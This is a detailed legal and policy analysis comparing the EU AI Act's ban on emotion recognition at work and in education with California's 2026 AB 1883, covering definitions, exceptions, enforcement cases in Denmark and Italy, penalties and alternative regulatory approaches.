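The European Commission interprets "emotions" broadly. The Act's examples include happiness, anger, embarrassment and satisfaction, and a vendor cannot avoid the ban by calling anger an "attitude". Physical states such as pain and tiredness do not count as emotions under the Act, and neither do expressions in themselves. A broadcaster may use software to count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, but software that labels an employee unhappy because they are not smiling infers an emotion.

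Microsoft's code of conduct makes the same distinction and leaves the same gap. The emotion ban probably would not stop an employer from setting a target of 200 smiles a day and reprimanding anyone who missed it, provided the software did not infer how they felt. Other laws might still prevent this.

The ban also applies only to inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Faces, voices, gestures, heartbeats, brain signals and typing rhythm can all provide such data, but the Commission says the words a person types cannot. Software may therefore infer anger from the text of an employee's email, but not from the way the employee typed it.

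### Workplaces, recruitment and schools

The Commission also defines "workplace" broadly, as any physical or virtual place where people work, including shops, cars and open-air sites. Under its reading, the ban protects contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. It also covers job applicants, because the imbalance of power already exists when they apply. An interview product that scored applicants' enthusiasm from their faces would therefore be illegal in the EU, but one that scored a transcript would fall outside the ban. MorphCast's move to California does not change the rules for its sales to European employers, because the Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU.

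The ban on emotion recognition in education covers public and private institutions at every level, from schools to vocational courses, and their admission procedures. Someone may choose to learn Spanish at home with an app that reads their emotions, but a college may not require its students to use it. A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to see whether they are looking at forbidden notes, but it may not use the same camera to detect anxiety.

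The European Commission accepts some uses in training. A drama school could let students practise with software that assessed their expressions, provided the results could not affect their marks. A call centre could use emotion recognition to train an agent, provided the results had no effect on assessment or promotion and nobody responsible for personnel saw them. These conditions are sensible but hard to check. An agent who does badly in training and then misses a promotion cannot easily find out whether the scores influenced the decision.

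### Medical and safety reasons

The Act allows employers and schools to use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* calls the Act's position firm because these are the only exceptions. A loose reading of either exception could defeat the ban, since almost any employer can say it monitors staff for their health.

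The Commission tries to prevent this by limiting therapeutic uses to medical devices with a CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. Software that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions would qualify, but a system that monitors general stress levels in an office or is meant to detect burnout or depression would not. Many of the wellbeing products sold to employers are therefore illegal in the EU if they analyse faces, voices or bodily signals.

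Safety means protecting life and health, so a shop could not monitor its cashiers' emotions to prevent theft. A factory could perhaps measure stress in someone handling dangerous chemicals. Even then, the factory would have to show a genuine need, consider less intrusive methods and limit how long and how widely it used the system. It could not reuse the data to assess the person's work. The European Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion beforehand, and notes that employers must also consult workers or their representatives where employment law requires it.

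### A call centre and a lorry

A few cases show how much depends on whose data the software uses and what kind it is. The table follows the Commission's interpretation.

| Use | Under the emotion ban | What else applies |
|---|---|---|
| A call centre analyses its agents' voices for anger | Prohibited | The GDPR and employment law |
| It analyses callers' voices for anger | Permitted | The duty to inform, the GDPR and, from December 2027, the high-risk duties |
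| It analyses its agents' written messages for anger | Outside the ban | The GDPR, employment law and probably the high-risk duties for monitoring staff |
| A haulage company's camera detects tired drivers | Outside the ban, because tiredness is not an emotion | The GDPR, employment law and possibly other high-risk duties |

The first two uses may involve the same recording. A company can comply by analysing only the caller's side of the conversation, and the Commission mentions helping staff to cope with angry customers as a legitimate purpose. But a manager could still use the callers' anger to rate the agents, as Budapest Bank did. The software would not have inferred the agents' emotions, so the ban would not clearly apply.

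The third use depends on the Commission's view that written text is not biometric data. A company could perhaps transcribe its agents' calls and legally analyse only the words for signs of anger, although detecting the same anger from tone of voice would be illegal. Neither reason in Recital 44 explains this difference well. For example, the imbalance of power between employer and employee is the same whether the employer reads messages or listens to calls.

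Driver monitoring is the easiest case. EU rules have required tiredness warnings in new cars since 2024, and the Act specifically excludes systems that detect tiredness in professional drivers and pilots to prevent accidents. If the same camera is also used to detect irritation, which is an emotion, the haulage company would need the safety exception. It would then have to show a specific danger, and wanting to improve drivers' mood would not be enough.

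A use that falls outside the Act's ban can still be unlawful. Article 5(1)(f) would not ban Budapest Bank's ranking of angry callers, for example, but the ranking would still break the GDPR if the bank ran it the same way. Countries may also protect workers more strictly than the Act does, and the European Commission accepts that they could forbid emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

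### Intentions, extra features and bystanders

Article 5(1)(f) refers only to emotions, while the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system also includes intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban seems not to cover intentions, but the Commission and the Dutch data protection authority read it as covering them. The difference could matter to a company that wanted to use employees' faces in video meetings to predict who was about to resign. If the ban didn't cover intentions, a vendor might keep selling the same product by changing the label "frustrated" to "likely to leave".

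The Commission does not define an intention, and one of its examples mixes emotion and intention. In it, a system infers from a student's voice or gestures that the student is furious and about to become violent. Fury is an emotion, while the coming violence is a prediction. Reading the ban to cover intentions as well would prevent evasion, but a company facing a large fine could reasonably argue that the legislators wrote "emotions or intentions" elsewhere and only "emotions" in the ban.

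It is also unclear how the ban applies when emotion recognition is only an extra feature. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a program that transcribes meetings but can also infer how the participants feel. An employer who turned the feature on would be using AI to infer emotions at work, but it is harder to determine whether a vendor may sell the program at all. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that the ability to infer emotions may be enough to bring a system on sale under the ban. Applied literally, that could cover the general-purpose models that companies use to write emails and summarise meetings, since they can describe a face or a voice if asked. But the Act's definition refers to a system's purpose, which points to a narrower test.

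Cameras aimed at customers also record staff. The European Commission says that a supermarket or bank may use them to look for suspicious customers provided it ensures that "no employees are being tracked". For a football stadium, it accepts that software used to detect aggressive spectators will inevitably analyse some security guards too. It considers this legal if the guards are not the target, the operator takes precautions and the results do not harm the guards. The stadium approach is more realistic, because a supermarket can hardly avoid recording its cashiers. But it leaves guards dependent on their employer's promise not to look at data it already holds.

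According to the Commission, a system that measures the general noise and mood of a crowd does not infer the emotions of any particular person. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that the rules do not properly distinguish moods from emotions. Emotions are also hard to separate from physical states in practice. If an employee scowled because of a migraine, the ban would cover a program that labelled the scowl "anger" but not one that labelled it "pain".

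### Two meanings of biometric data

The most important legal dispute is over the definition of biometric data. Under the GDPR, the data must allow unique identification, a requirement that the AI Act's own definition does not include. But Recital 14 of the Act says the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's definition, so it is unclear which meaning governs the ban.

A program might measure 17 facial movements, record that an employee's brow is lowered and then delete the picture. Those 17 measurements probably could not identify anyone. They are biometric data under the plain words of the AI Act but not under the GDPR. If the GDPR's definition governed both laws, a vendor could design its product to discard anything that might identify a person, then argue that the ban did not apply. ViaQuatro made a similar argument about its platform doors, saying they detected faces without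 recognising them.

The European Commission applies each law's own definition of biometric data to that law. This reading suits the ban's purpose much better, because employers already know who their workers are, so the danger to a worker does not depend on whether the software can identify them from a database. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, also quotes the AI Act's definition in *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner* and refers readers to the Commission for details. Future of Privacy Forum objects that the Commission has disregarded Recital 14. A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to resolve doubts, and a company with enough at stake may ask them to do so.

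Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, but the Commission reads the ban as covering only systems that use it. The Commission takes this limit from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, for consistency with the Act's other rules, and Recital 44 also refers to biometric data. A court could disagree and extend the ban to written messages. Vendors of sentiment analysis for office chat therefore rely on an interpretation that is probably right but that no court has confirmed.

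### Police and borders

Police and border agencies may still use emotion recognition on the public. The Act classes it as high-risk and separately lists "polygraphs or similar tools" used by police, migration and border authorities, a description that would fit iBorderCtrl's interview software. The listing does not authorise their use, so an agency also needs a basis in EU or national law and must meet the usual requirements of necessity and proportionality.

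The duty to inform people under Article 50(3) does not apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes, provided there are safeguards for other people. Police could therefore screen a crowd without telling the people in it. A border guard deciding whether to admit a tourist is not necessarily investigating a crime, so travellers would probably have to be told about a lie detector at an immigration desk. The Act also keeps police, migration and border systems in a non-public part of the EU's register. It does not cover systems used exclusively for national security or defence.

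Article 5(1)(d) may also prohibit some police systems. It forbids using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. A program that marked passengers as future attackers because they looked nervous might break this rule if a court regarded its analysis as profiling. The article allows software that supports an officer's assessment of verifiable facts linked to a crime.

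The ban protects people unevenly. A police chief may not use software to infer whether an officer at the airport is angry, because the airport is the officer's workplace, but the officer may use it on passengers if national law permits. A frightened asylum seeker has less power over the officer than the officer has over the chief, and may have much more to lose from a wrong result.

Shops and advertisers can also largely continue to use emotion recognition. The Commission confirms that the emotion ban does not cover personalised marketing based on customers' voices or "intelligent billboards" that respond to passers-by. Two other prohibitions could apply if an advertiser manipulated people or exploited their vulnerabilities, but only if this distorted their behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. A lender that timed its offers to signs of despair might meet that standard,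 but a screen that showed an ice cream to someone who looked cheerful would not.

### The delay and the fines

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, the same day as the duty to inform. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards for companies to follow were not ready. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member governments, decided on 29 June, five weeks before the old deadline.

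A shop that analyses its customers' emotions has to tell them so, but until December 2027 the Act does not require the software's provider to assess risks or disclose error rates. The delay may also have a lasting effect, because under the Act as adopted in 2024, most high-risk systems already on the market when these duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A later start gives vendors more time to sell exempt systems, though those intended for public authorities must eventually comply.

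The delay did not affect the ban on emotion inference at work and in education. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports 7% as the top of the range. For breaches of the high-risk duties or the duty to inform, the maximum is 3% or €15 million, again whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined up to €700,000 for selling a banned system, and a group with a turnover of €1 billion up to €70 million. Each country decides how far its regulators may fine public bodies.

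These fines became available on 2 August 2025, six months after the ban took effect. Member states were supposed to appoint their enforcement authorities by the same date, but many were late. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points included only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In the other countries, an employee who suspected a breach might not have known where to complain.

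### Denmark's inspections and Italy's warning

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of any company being fined under the emotion ban. Denmark has been among the more active countries. In September, its digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

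These inspections are not necessarily about emotion recognition. The agency supervises five of the prohibitions, including those on manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people and social scoring, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. The choice of industry fits either concern, since a telemarketer might break the emotion ban by monitoring its agents' voices, or one of the other bans by pressuring elderly customers.

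Denmark's arrangements were still incomplete when the duty to inform and other new rules took effect in August. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the country had not yet appointed a national supervisor and that people had no way to file complaints in Denmark. This presumably referred to the new rules, since the digital agency was already responsible for the emotion ban.

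The clearest case about emotion recognition at work comes from Italy, although it ended without a fine. Myndoor, a start-up near Milan, sells a plug-in that estimates employees' stress from the messages they write in Slack and Microsoft Teams. Employers buy the plug-in, and each worker chooses whether to turn it on. The Italian data protection authority inspected the company in June 2025 after press reports that many public bodies were using the plug-in (Garante Privacy, 2026). Myndoor told the inspectors that the public body in question had not bought it.

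The authority was most concerned about a weekly report for employers. Myndoor produced the report only if at least ten workers had the plug-in switched on. It covered the whole workforce rather than single departments, and employers could view it but not download any data. Only one company had ever received a report, and it could not have worked out whose messages the report was based on. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian Data Protection Authority closed investigation into Myndoor*, the authority closed the case on 14 May 2026 without establishing a violation. However, it formally warned Myndoor that sending such reports in future would probably be illegal.

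The authority also relied on laws other than the AI Act. Italian law has barred employers since 1970 from collecting information about workers that is irrelevant to their jobs, and the authority said this includes stress and emotional state. Employers also cannot carry out preventive medicine themselves, because that is the company doctor's role. The GDPR requires developers to build such limits into their products, so the authority told Myndoor to make it technically impossible for employers to obtain the information, even indirectly. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* (2026) describes the decision as the first in which a European data protection regulator explicitly applied both the GDPR and the AI Act to a commercial personnel management product.

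The warning was justified even with the minimum of ten people. Suppose the report gives an average stress score of 95 out of 100 for ten people. Their scores total 950, and any nine of them can account for at most 900, so nobody scored below 50. An employer who knew which ten had switched on the plug-in would learn that each of them was at least moderately stressed, without knowing anyone's exact score.

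The authority also cited Article 5(1)(f), which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines because Myndoor's software analyses written text, which the Commission considers outside the ban. The case is a weak precedent, since the warning concerned future conduct and the authority could have reached the same conclusion from data protection and employment law alone. But it shows that a vendor cannot rely on the Commission's view of text to assume it is safe.

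### Whether to ban it everywhere

The EU came closer to a wider ban than the final Act suggests. In 2021 the Commission proposed stricter rules for emotion recognition by police and migration authorities, but for most other uses it proposed only that people be told when the technology was used on them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, jointly replied that using AI to infer emotions was "highly undesirable and should be prohibited". According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they would have allowed exceptions for well-specified uses such as health or research. Campaign groups including Access Now and ARTICLE 19 also wanted a legal ban.

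In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and education. National governments resisted limits on their police, and the compromise reached that December banned it only in workplaces and education. Technology companies had generally argued for regulating each use according to its risk. Their argument has some force. Software that misjudges a job applicant might also help a blind person follow a conversation or let a game respond to a willing player, and a total ban would deprive people of uses they had chosen.

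Rules based on use are hard to enforce because buyers can change how they use a system after the sale. A supermarket may buy software to detect angry customers and later use it to monitor its cashiers, and a regulator would have to inspect the shop to notice. A general ban would be much easier to enforce, since the product's existence would prove the breach. That advantage has shrunk because general-purpose models can now recognise angry faces too, and no regulator could ban every program with that ability.

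Another problem, according to some scholars, is that a ban imposed because a technology doesn't work becomes harder to justify as the technology improves. The Commission reviews the 2024 Act's list of prohibitions every year, and a vendor could lobby for an amendment using a study showing that its software agreed closely with what employees said they felt. The vendor could not rely on that study in court, because the ban has no exception for accurate systems.

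The scientific argument also does not explain why the Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education. If faces are too unreliable for a teacher to judge who is bored, police should not rely on them to decide whom to search either. Unequal power is a more durable reason for the ban, because even a perfectly accurate system would expose employees' feelings to someone who controls their pay. But this reason would also justify banning police and border use, where the inequality is greater. The ban's limits owe more to the bargaining of December 2023.

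## California's 2026 workplace ban and other American proposals

Political bargaining also shaped California's ban on emotion recognition at work, Assembly Bill 1883 (AB 1883). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it became Chapter 853 of that year's statutes. Two days later, Santiago (2026), in *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*, still described the ban as something to come. Other states regulate workplace surveillance, but the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, call California's specific rules on emotion and brain data unusual.

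The bill has no urgency clause and sets no start date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What employers may not do

Section 1581 of California's Labor Code, which GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces, bars employers from using "a workplace surveillance tool that uses artificial intelligence on employees" for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state". It also bars them from using such a tool for "collecting neural data".

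The definitions are broad. An employer is anyone who employs people or controls their wages, hours or working conditions, directly or through an agent. This includes state agencies, the University of California, cities, school districts and businesses that hire through labour contractors. A surveillance tool is any system that collects or helps to collect employees' data, communications, biometrics or behaviour by means other than a person watching directly.

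Neural data is information obtained by measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, not inferred from other information. A headband that records brain waves collects neural data, but a camera that estimates tiredness from drooping eyelids does not. Employers may not collect neural data with AI surveillance tools, even if nobody uses it to infer an emotion. According to CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026), devices that collect neural data can help predict when people will be most productive and when they should take a break.

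Section 1583 exempts work on aircraft for the national airspace and on products for national security, military, space or defence purposes. The exemption covers only operations in which an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract, so a rocket manufacturer could not rely on it to monitor the moods of unrelated staff, such as canteen workers.

### How the bill shrank between February and August

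Assembly member Isaac Bryan introduced AB 1883 on 12 February, after a similar bill of his stalled in 2025. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), a record of the bill's versions and committee papers, shows how much was cut from the bill as it was revised.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 12 February | Banned tools with emotion, face or gait recognition (except faces for unlocking devices and doors), neural data collection, and inferring protected status such as religion or disability. Workers could sue |
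| 13 April | Banned inferences about emotion instead of "emotion recognition technology", which the bill had defined by biometric and physical data |
| 18 May | Restricted face recognition only when used to fire, discipline or cut off workers. Added the federal exemption |
| 2 July | Dropped the rules on gait, faces, protected status and legally protected activity. Limited the ban to tools that use AI |
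| 13 August | Removed workers' right to sue for damages, and protection for independent contractors |
| 21 August | Banned using a tool to infer emotions, instead of any tool "capable" of it. Made enforcement optional for the Labor Commissioner |

The last change in the table was a concession, but it also improved the wording. The July version could have made ordinary meeting software illegal if it contained a general-purpose model. Under the final version, legality depends on what the employer uses the tool for, which is fairer but makes violations harder to prove.

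The Senate passed the bill 28 to 9, and the Assembly approved the final version 56 to 8. The same day Newsom signed the bill, he also signed SB 947, which partly preserves some of what Bryan gave up and takes effect on 1 July 2027. It forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. According to Tobey and colleagues, it also forbids using such a system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against those workers.

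### The case for and against the ban

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored AB 1883. The main example of emotion recognition in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 1883* (2026), is the call-centre software used at MetLife and the health insurer Humana. The unions argued that such tools may misread expressions from other cultures and wrongly mark some people's speech as aggressive. They also objected to employers learning about feelings that workers had not chosen to share.

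Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, added that state privacy law already gives some workers rights over their data but leaves out public employees and small companies. AB 1883 covers both. Bryan argued that low-paid workers, such as those in warehouses and hotels, face some of the most invasive monitoring.

Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce said a blanket ban would prohibit legitimate tools, such as software that detects dangerous driving, shouting, theft or inappropriate behaviour towards customers. The California Farm Bureau objected in *Numerous Bills Restricting Common Workplace Technologies Advance* (2026) that the April version would severely restrict safety and management tools.

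Most of these examples do not require inferring an emotion. A microphone can detect a shout from its volume, and a vehicle can record hard braking without assessing whether the driver is angry. The businesses' point is stronger for tools that are supposed to spot a threatening person before anything has happened, because those tools depend on reading a mood or an intention.

Counties and cities worried about security cameras, key fobs and office chat programs such as Slack. The final law lets them keep all of these, provided they do not use AI to infer employees' emotions from the data. Fresno County warned of lawsuits by employees and penalties of $500 per employee. Legislative staff were still quoting this objection in late August, although Bryan had by then removed the general right to sue and the words "per employee".

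### Written messages and job applicants

AB 1883 appears to cover written messages, unlike the EU's ban as the European Commission interprets it. AB 1883's definition of a surveillance tool includes software that collects communications, and nothing in section 1581 requires biometric data. The February version was limited to biometric data, but legislators removed that limit in April. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the ban as one on predicting emotions from biometric data, which fits the February wording better than the final law.

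An employer that uses AI to score each person's Slack messages for anger would therefore probably break the law. A filter that searches for explicit threats is easier to defend, because it classifies what someone wrote, not how they feel. Staff surveys fall between these cases, because employees may report that they are unhappy by ticking a box, but software may also infer it from their written comments.

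Job applicants appear to have no protection under AB 1883, because the law defines an employee as a person an employer employs. The Senate labour committee's analysis cited HireVue's scoring of applicants' tone of voice as an example of workplace AI, yet the ban would not stop employers from scoring outside applicants this way. The law would protect an employee seeking a promotion but not an outside applicant who takes the same video interview for the same job.

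California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, may also help outside applicants. They state that software analysing an applicant's voice or facial expressions may discriminate, for example by disability or national origin. But an applicant who relies on them has to show discrimination, and a system could be inaccurate without discriminating if it misreads everyone equally often.

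The law also does not specify whose emotions count. It refers to using a tool "on employees" to infer "an individual's" emotional state, and a caller is also an individual. A call centre that records both sides of a conversation but scores only the caller's anger could argue that it is not using the tool on its agents. That argument would be weaker if the centre used callers' anger to rate its agents.

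### Two readings of the safety clause

Section 1581 also provides that it does not stop an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. The clause could allow employers to infer emotions to keep people safe, or it could merely confirm that safety tools remain legal if they do not infer emotions or collect neural data.

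Tobey and colleagues read the clause as an exception, and HR Dive reported that the bill would permit such tools to ensure safety. The bill's history supports this reading. Until July, the clause allowed safety tools only if they did not use AI to make inferences based on workers' emotions. Legislators then removed that condition. The narrow reading would also make the words "to ensure safety" pointless, because a tool that does neither of the forbidden things would be legal anyway.

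In July, the official summary at the head of the bill listed safety among the exemptions. From 13 August it listed only the federal exemption, although the clause itself had not changed. A court might take this as a sign that legislators did not intend a general safety exception. The broad reading still seems more likely to succeed, and it would leave a large gap because an employer could describe stress monitoring as accident prevention. The EU's safety exception is also open to abuse, but the Commission has published limits for it.

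The disagreement matters most for devices such as SmartCap, a headband that measures brain waves to warn mine workers and others when they are becoming dangerously tired. Its maker says the customer owns the data and can configure the reports. An employer could keep using SmartCap for safety under the broad reading, but doing so would break the law from January under the narrow one. A camera that detects only drowsiness is probably legal under either reading, because tiredness is not obviously an emotional state.

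### Who can collect the $500

An employer that breaks the law may have to pay up to $500 for each violation. The Labor Commissioner, who mainly enforces wage laws, may investigate and issue citations, and public prosecutors may go to court. The prosecutors' general power to enforce the Labor Code expires on 1 January 2029 unless legislators extend it. A court might award more than $500 per violation, because an oddly worded clause about injunctions also mentions punitive damages.

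The law does not define what counts as one violation, so the maximum penalty for a call centre that scores the voices of 200 agents on 250 working days is unclear. It is $500 if buying and running the software is one violation, $100,000 if each agent counts once, and $25 million if each agent counts once a day. The February version set the penalty "per employee", and removing those words gives employers an argument for a lower count.

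Legislators removed workers' right to sue for damages, as the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* also notes, but they kept a sentence under which "an employee, the Labor Commissioner, or a public prosecutor may recover a penalty". That sentence may mean only that the employee can receive the money after an official wins the case. The August amendments support this reading, since they also deleted a reference to the procedure employees normally use to bring wage claims.

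Workers may have another way to sue, though no court has decided the question. The Senate Appropriations Committee noted that California's Private Attorneys General Act lets employees seek civil penalties for Labor Code violations on behalf of themselves, their colleagues and the state. AB 1883 is part of the Labor Code and doesn't exclude such suits. Employers will argue that legislators deliberately removed private lawsuits, but the clause they removed concerned damages, not penalties.

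The answer will affect how often anyone enforces the ban. The committee estimated that enforcement would cost the Labor Commissioner's office about $2.5 million a year, which equals the maximum penalty for 5,000 violations. The office already has a heavy load of unpaid wage claims and may not make hidden mood-scoring software a priority.

### California and the EU compared

The table uses the more likely reading of AB 1883 where the text is unclear, and the European Commission's interpretation of the EU ban.

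| | California's AB 1883 | EU ban on emotion inference |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Any data about employees, including written messages, plus a separate ban on collecting neural data | Biometric data only |
| People covered | Employees, but not outside applicants or independent contractors | Workers, contractors, applicants, pupils and students |
| Exceptions | Safety, and some federally regulated aviation, space and defence work | Medical or safety reasons |
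| Maximum penalty | $500 per violation, perhaps with punitive damages | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (the lower for small companies) |
| Enforcement | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | National authorities |

California's ban applies to employers but not to the companies that sell the software, so MorphCast can still sell from its new California headquarters to employers in other states. The EU's ban also covers sellers, which lets a regulator stop a product with one action against the seller instead of pursuing each customer.

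California's ban also has no medical exception. An employer that gave an autistic employee software for interpreting colleagues' expressions would be using AI on those colleagues, and might need to argue that the software was not a surveillance tool. The EU would allow the same software if it were an approved medical device.

### Consent laws and bills elsewhere

Before AB 1883, American law regulated emotion recognition mostly indirectly, through rules on biometric data. Illinois, Texas and Washington restrict the collection of certain biometric identifiers without notice or consent. The Illinois law has had the most effect on employers because individuals can sue under it, although a 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same data by the same method. In Texas only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

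These laws protect biometric data but don't restrict inferring emotions from it. A company that gets signed consent to scan someone's face geometry can then score the face for contempt. Software that measures only how loudly someone speaks, or that reads their messages, might not collect a biometric identifier, so the laws might not cover it.

Since 2022, New York has required private employers to tell new staff in writing if they monitor employees' electronic communications. The state's BOSS Act, a bill first introduced in 2023, would go further and forbid monitoring tools that include face, gait or emotion recognition, much like California's February version. It does not appear to have become law. A 2024 New Jersey bill would have required consent before AI analysed a video interview, as Illinois already does, but it does not appear to have become law either.

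In Congress, the Stop Spying Bosses Act would make employers disclose their surveillance of workers and would ban some kinds of it. The No Robot Bosses Act would require employers to test automated decision systems for effectiveness and discrimination before using them. Members introduced both in 2023, and neither has passed.

### Deceptive claims about accuracy

Regulators can use existing consumer protection law against false marketing. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that unsupported claims about the accuracy of biometric technology could be deceptive. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, a seller of facial recognition software, of claiming without evidence that its product had no racial or gender bias. The company agreed to stop making such claims unless it had reliable tests to support them.

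The FTC could apply the same reasoning to a vendor that promises to reveal what employees feel, but it does not appear to have brought such a case. The approach would suit vendors' exaggerated claims, but it would do little against a vendor that advertises honestly, for example by promising only to count smiles, or an employer that knowingly uses unreliable software.

### Attempts to override state laws

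Federal law could override state laws such as AB 1883. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked officials to draft legislation that would override many of them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and Congress does not appear to have passed such legislation by December 2026.

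The federal government still favours a lighter approach. The day before Newsom signed AB 1883, technology leaders signed a voluntary accord with Trump to "self-police" AI development, ABC News reported. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the contrast between the two events as a sign of growing tension over who should govern AI.

AB 1883 is probably easier to defend than many state AI laws. It regulates how employers treat their staff, which states have done for more than a century, and doesn't require AI developers to change their models. But Congress could still override it with a broadly worded law.

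### What each alternative to a ban would achieve

Consent works best when people can refuse without consequences, but at work a refusal can stand out. If 95 of 100 agents agree to voice analysis, the five who refuse are easy to notice. Workers also can't give fully informed consent if nobody knows how often the software is wrong.

Disclosure gives workers and unions something to bargain over. Employees of larger private companies in California can already ask to see the data their employer holds about them, including inferences, and to have mistakes corrected, but they are unlikely to ask about emotion scores if they don't know the scores exist.

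Two California bills would have required employers to disclose surveillance tools without being asked. AB 1898 would have required 90 days' written notice before an employer introduced an AI tool for surveillance or employment decisions, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 1898* (2026). It never left the Assembly's appropriations committee. SB 238 would have required employers to report all their surveillance tools to the state every year. It was still in committee when its author cancelled a hearing in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB238*.

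Legislators probably passed the ban but not the milder reporting duties because the ban affects a few unpopular products, while the duties would have applied to every employer with a time clock or a camera. Without those duties, the ban will be harder to enforce, because an employee usually cannot tell whether software is scoring a recorded call. A register of surveillance tools would give the Labor Commissioner a starting point for investigations.

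Mandatory validation would deal most directly with inaccurate software. A useful rule would require sellers to compare the software's output with what people say they feel, in the setting where customers will use it, and to publish error rates for each group. Suppose the false positive rate for anger is about 5%, and a regulator wants to know it to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. The number of people needed is

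n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456

All of them must be people who say they are not angry, and each group needs its own sample, so eight groups would require about 3,650 people. A large vendor could afford that but a small employer could not, so the duty should fall mainly on vendors.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers to commission and publish yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers, partly because employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Like HireVue's bias audits, the required audits do not test whether a tool predicts job performance.

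WilmerHale reports that two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, make California the third state with a recognised framework for independent AI audits, after Connecticut and Virginia. Auditors could test emotion recognition systems against people's own reports of their feelings if a law or a customer required it.

A ban is the better rule for scores about individual employees, because consent is rarely free and validation addresses only errors, not the loss of privacy. Validation makes more sense where an employer is trying to prevent a specific danger, such as a driver falling asleep, and the law could require it as a condition of using a safety exception. AB 1883 has no such requirement, so on the broad reading an employer could claim the exception for software that has not been shown to improve safety.
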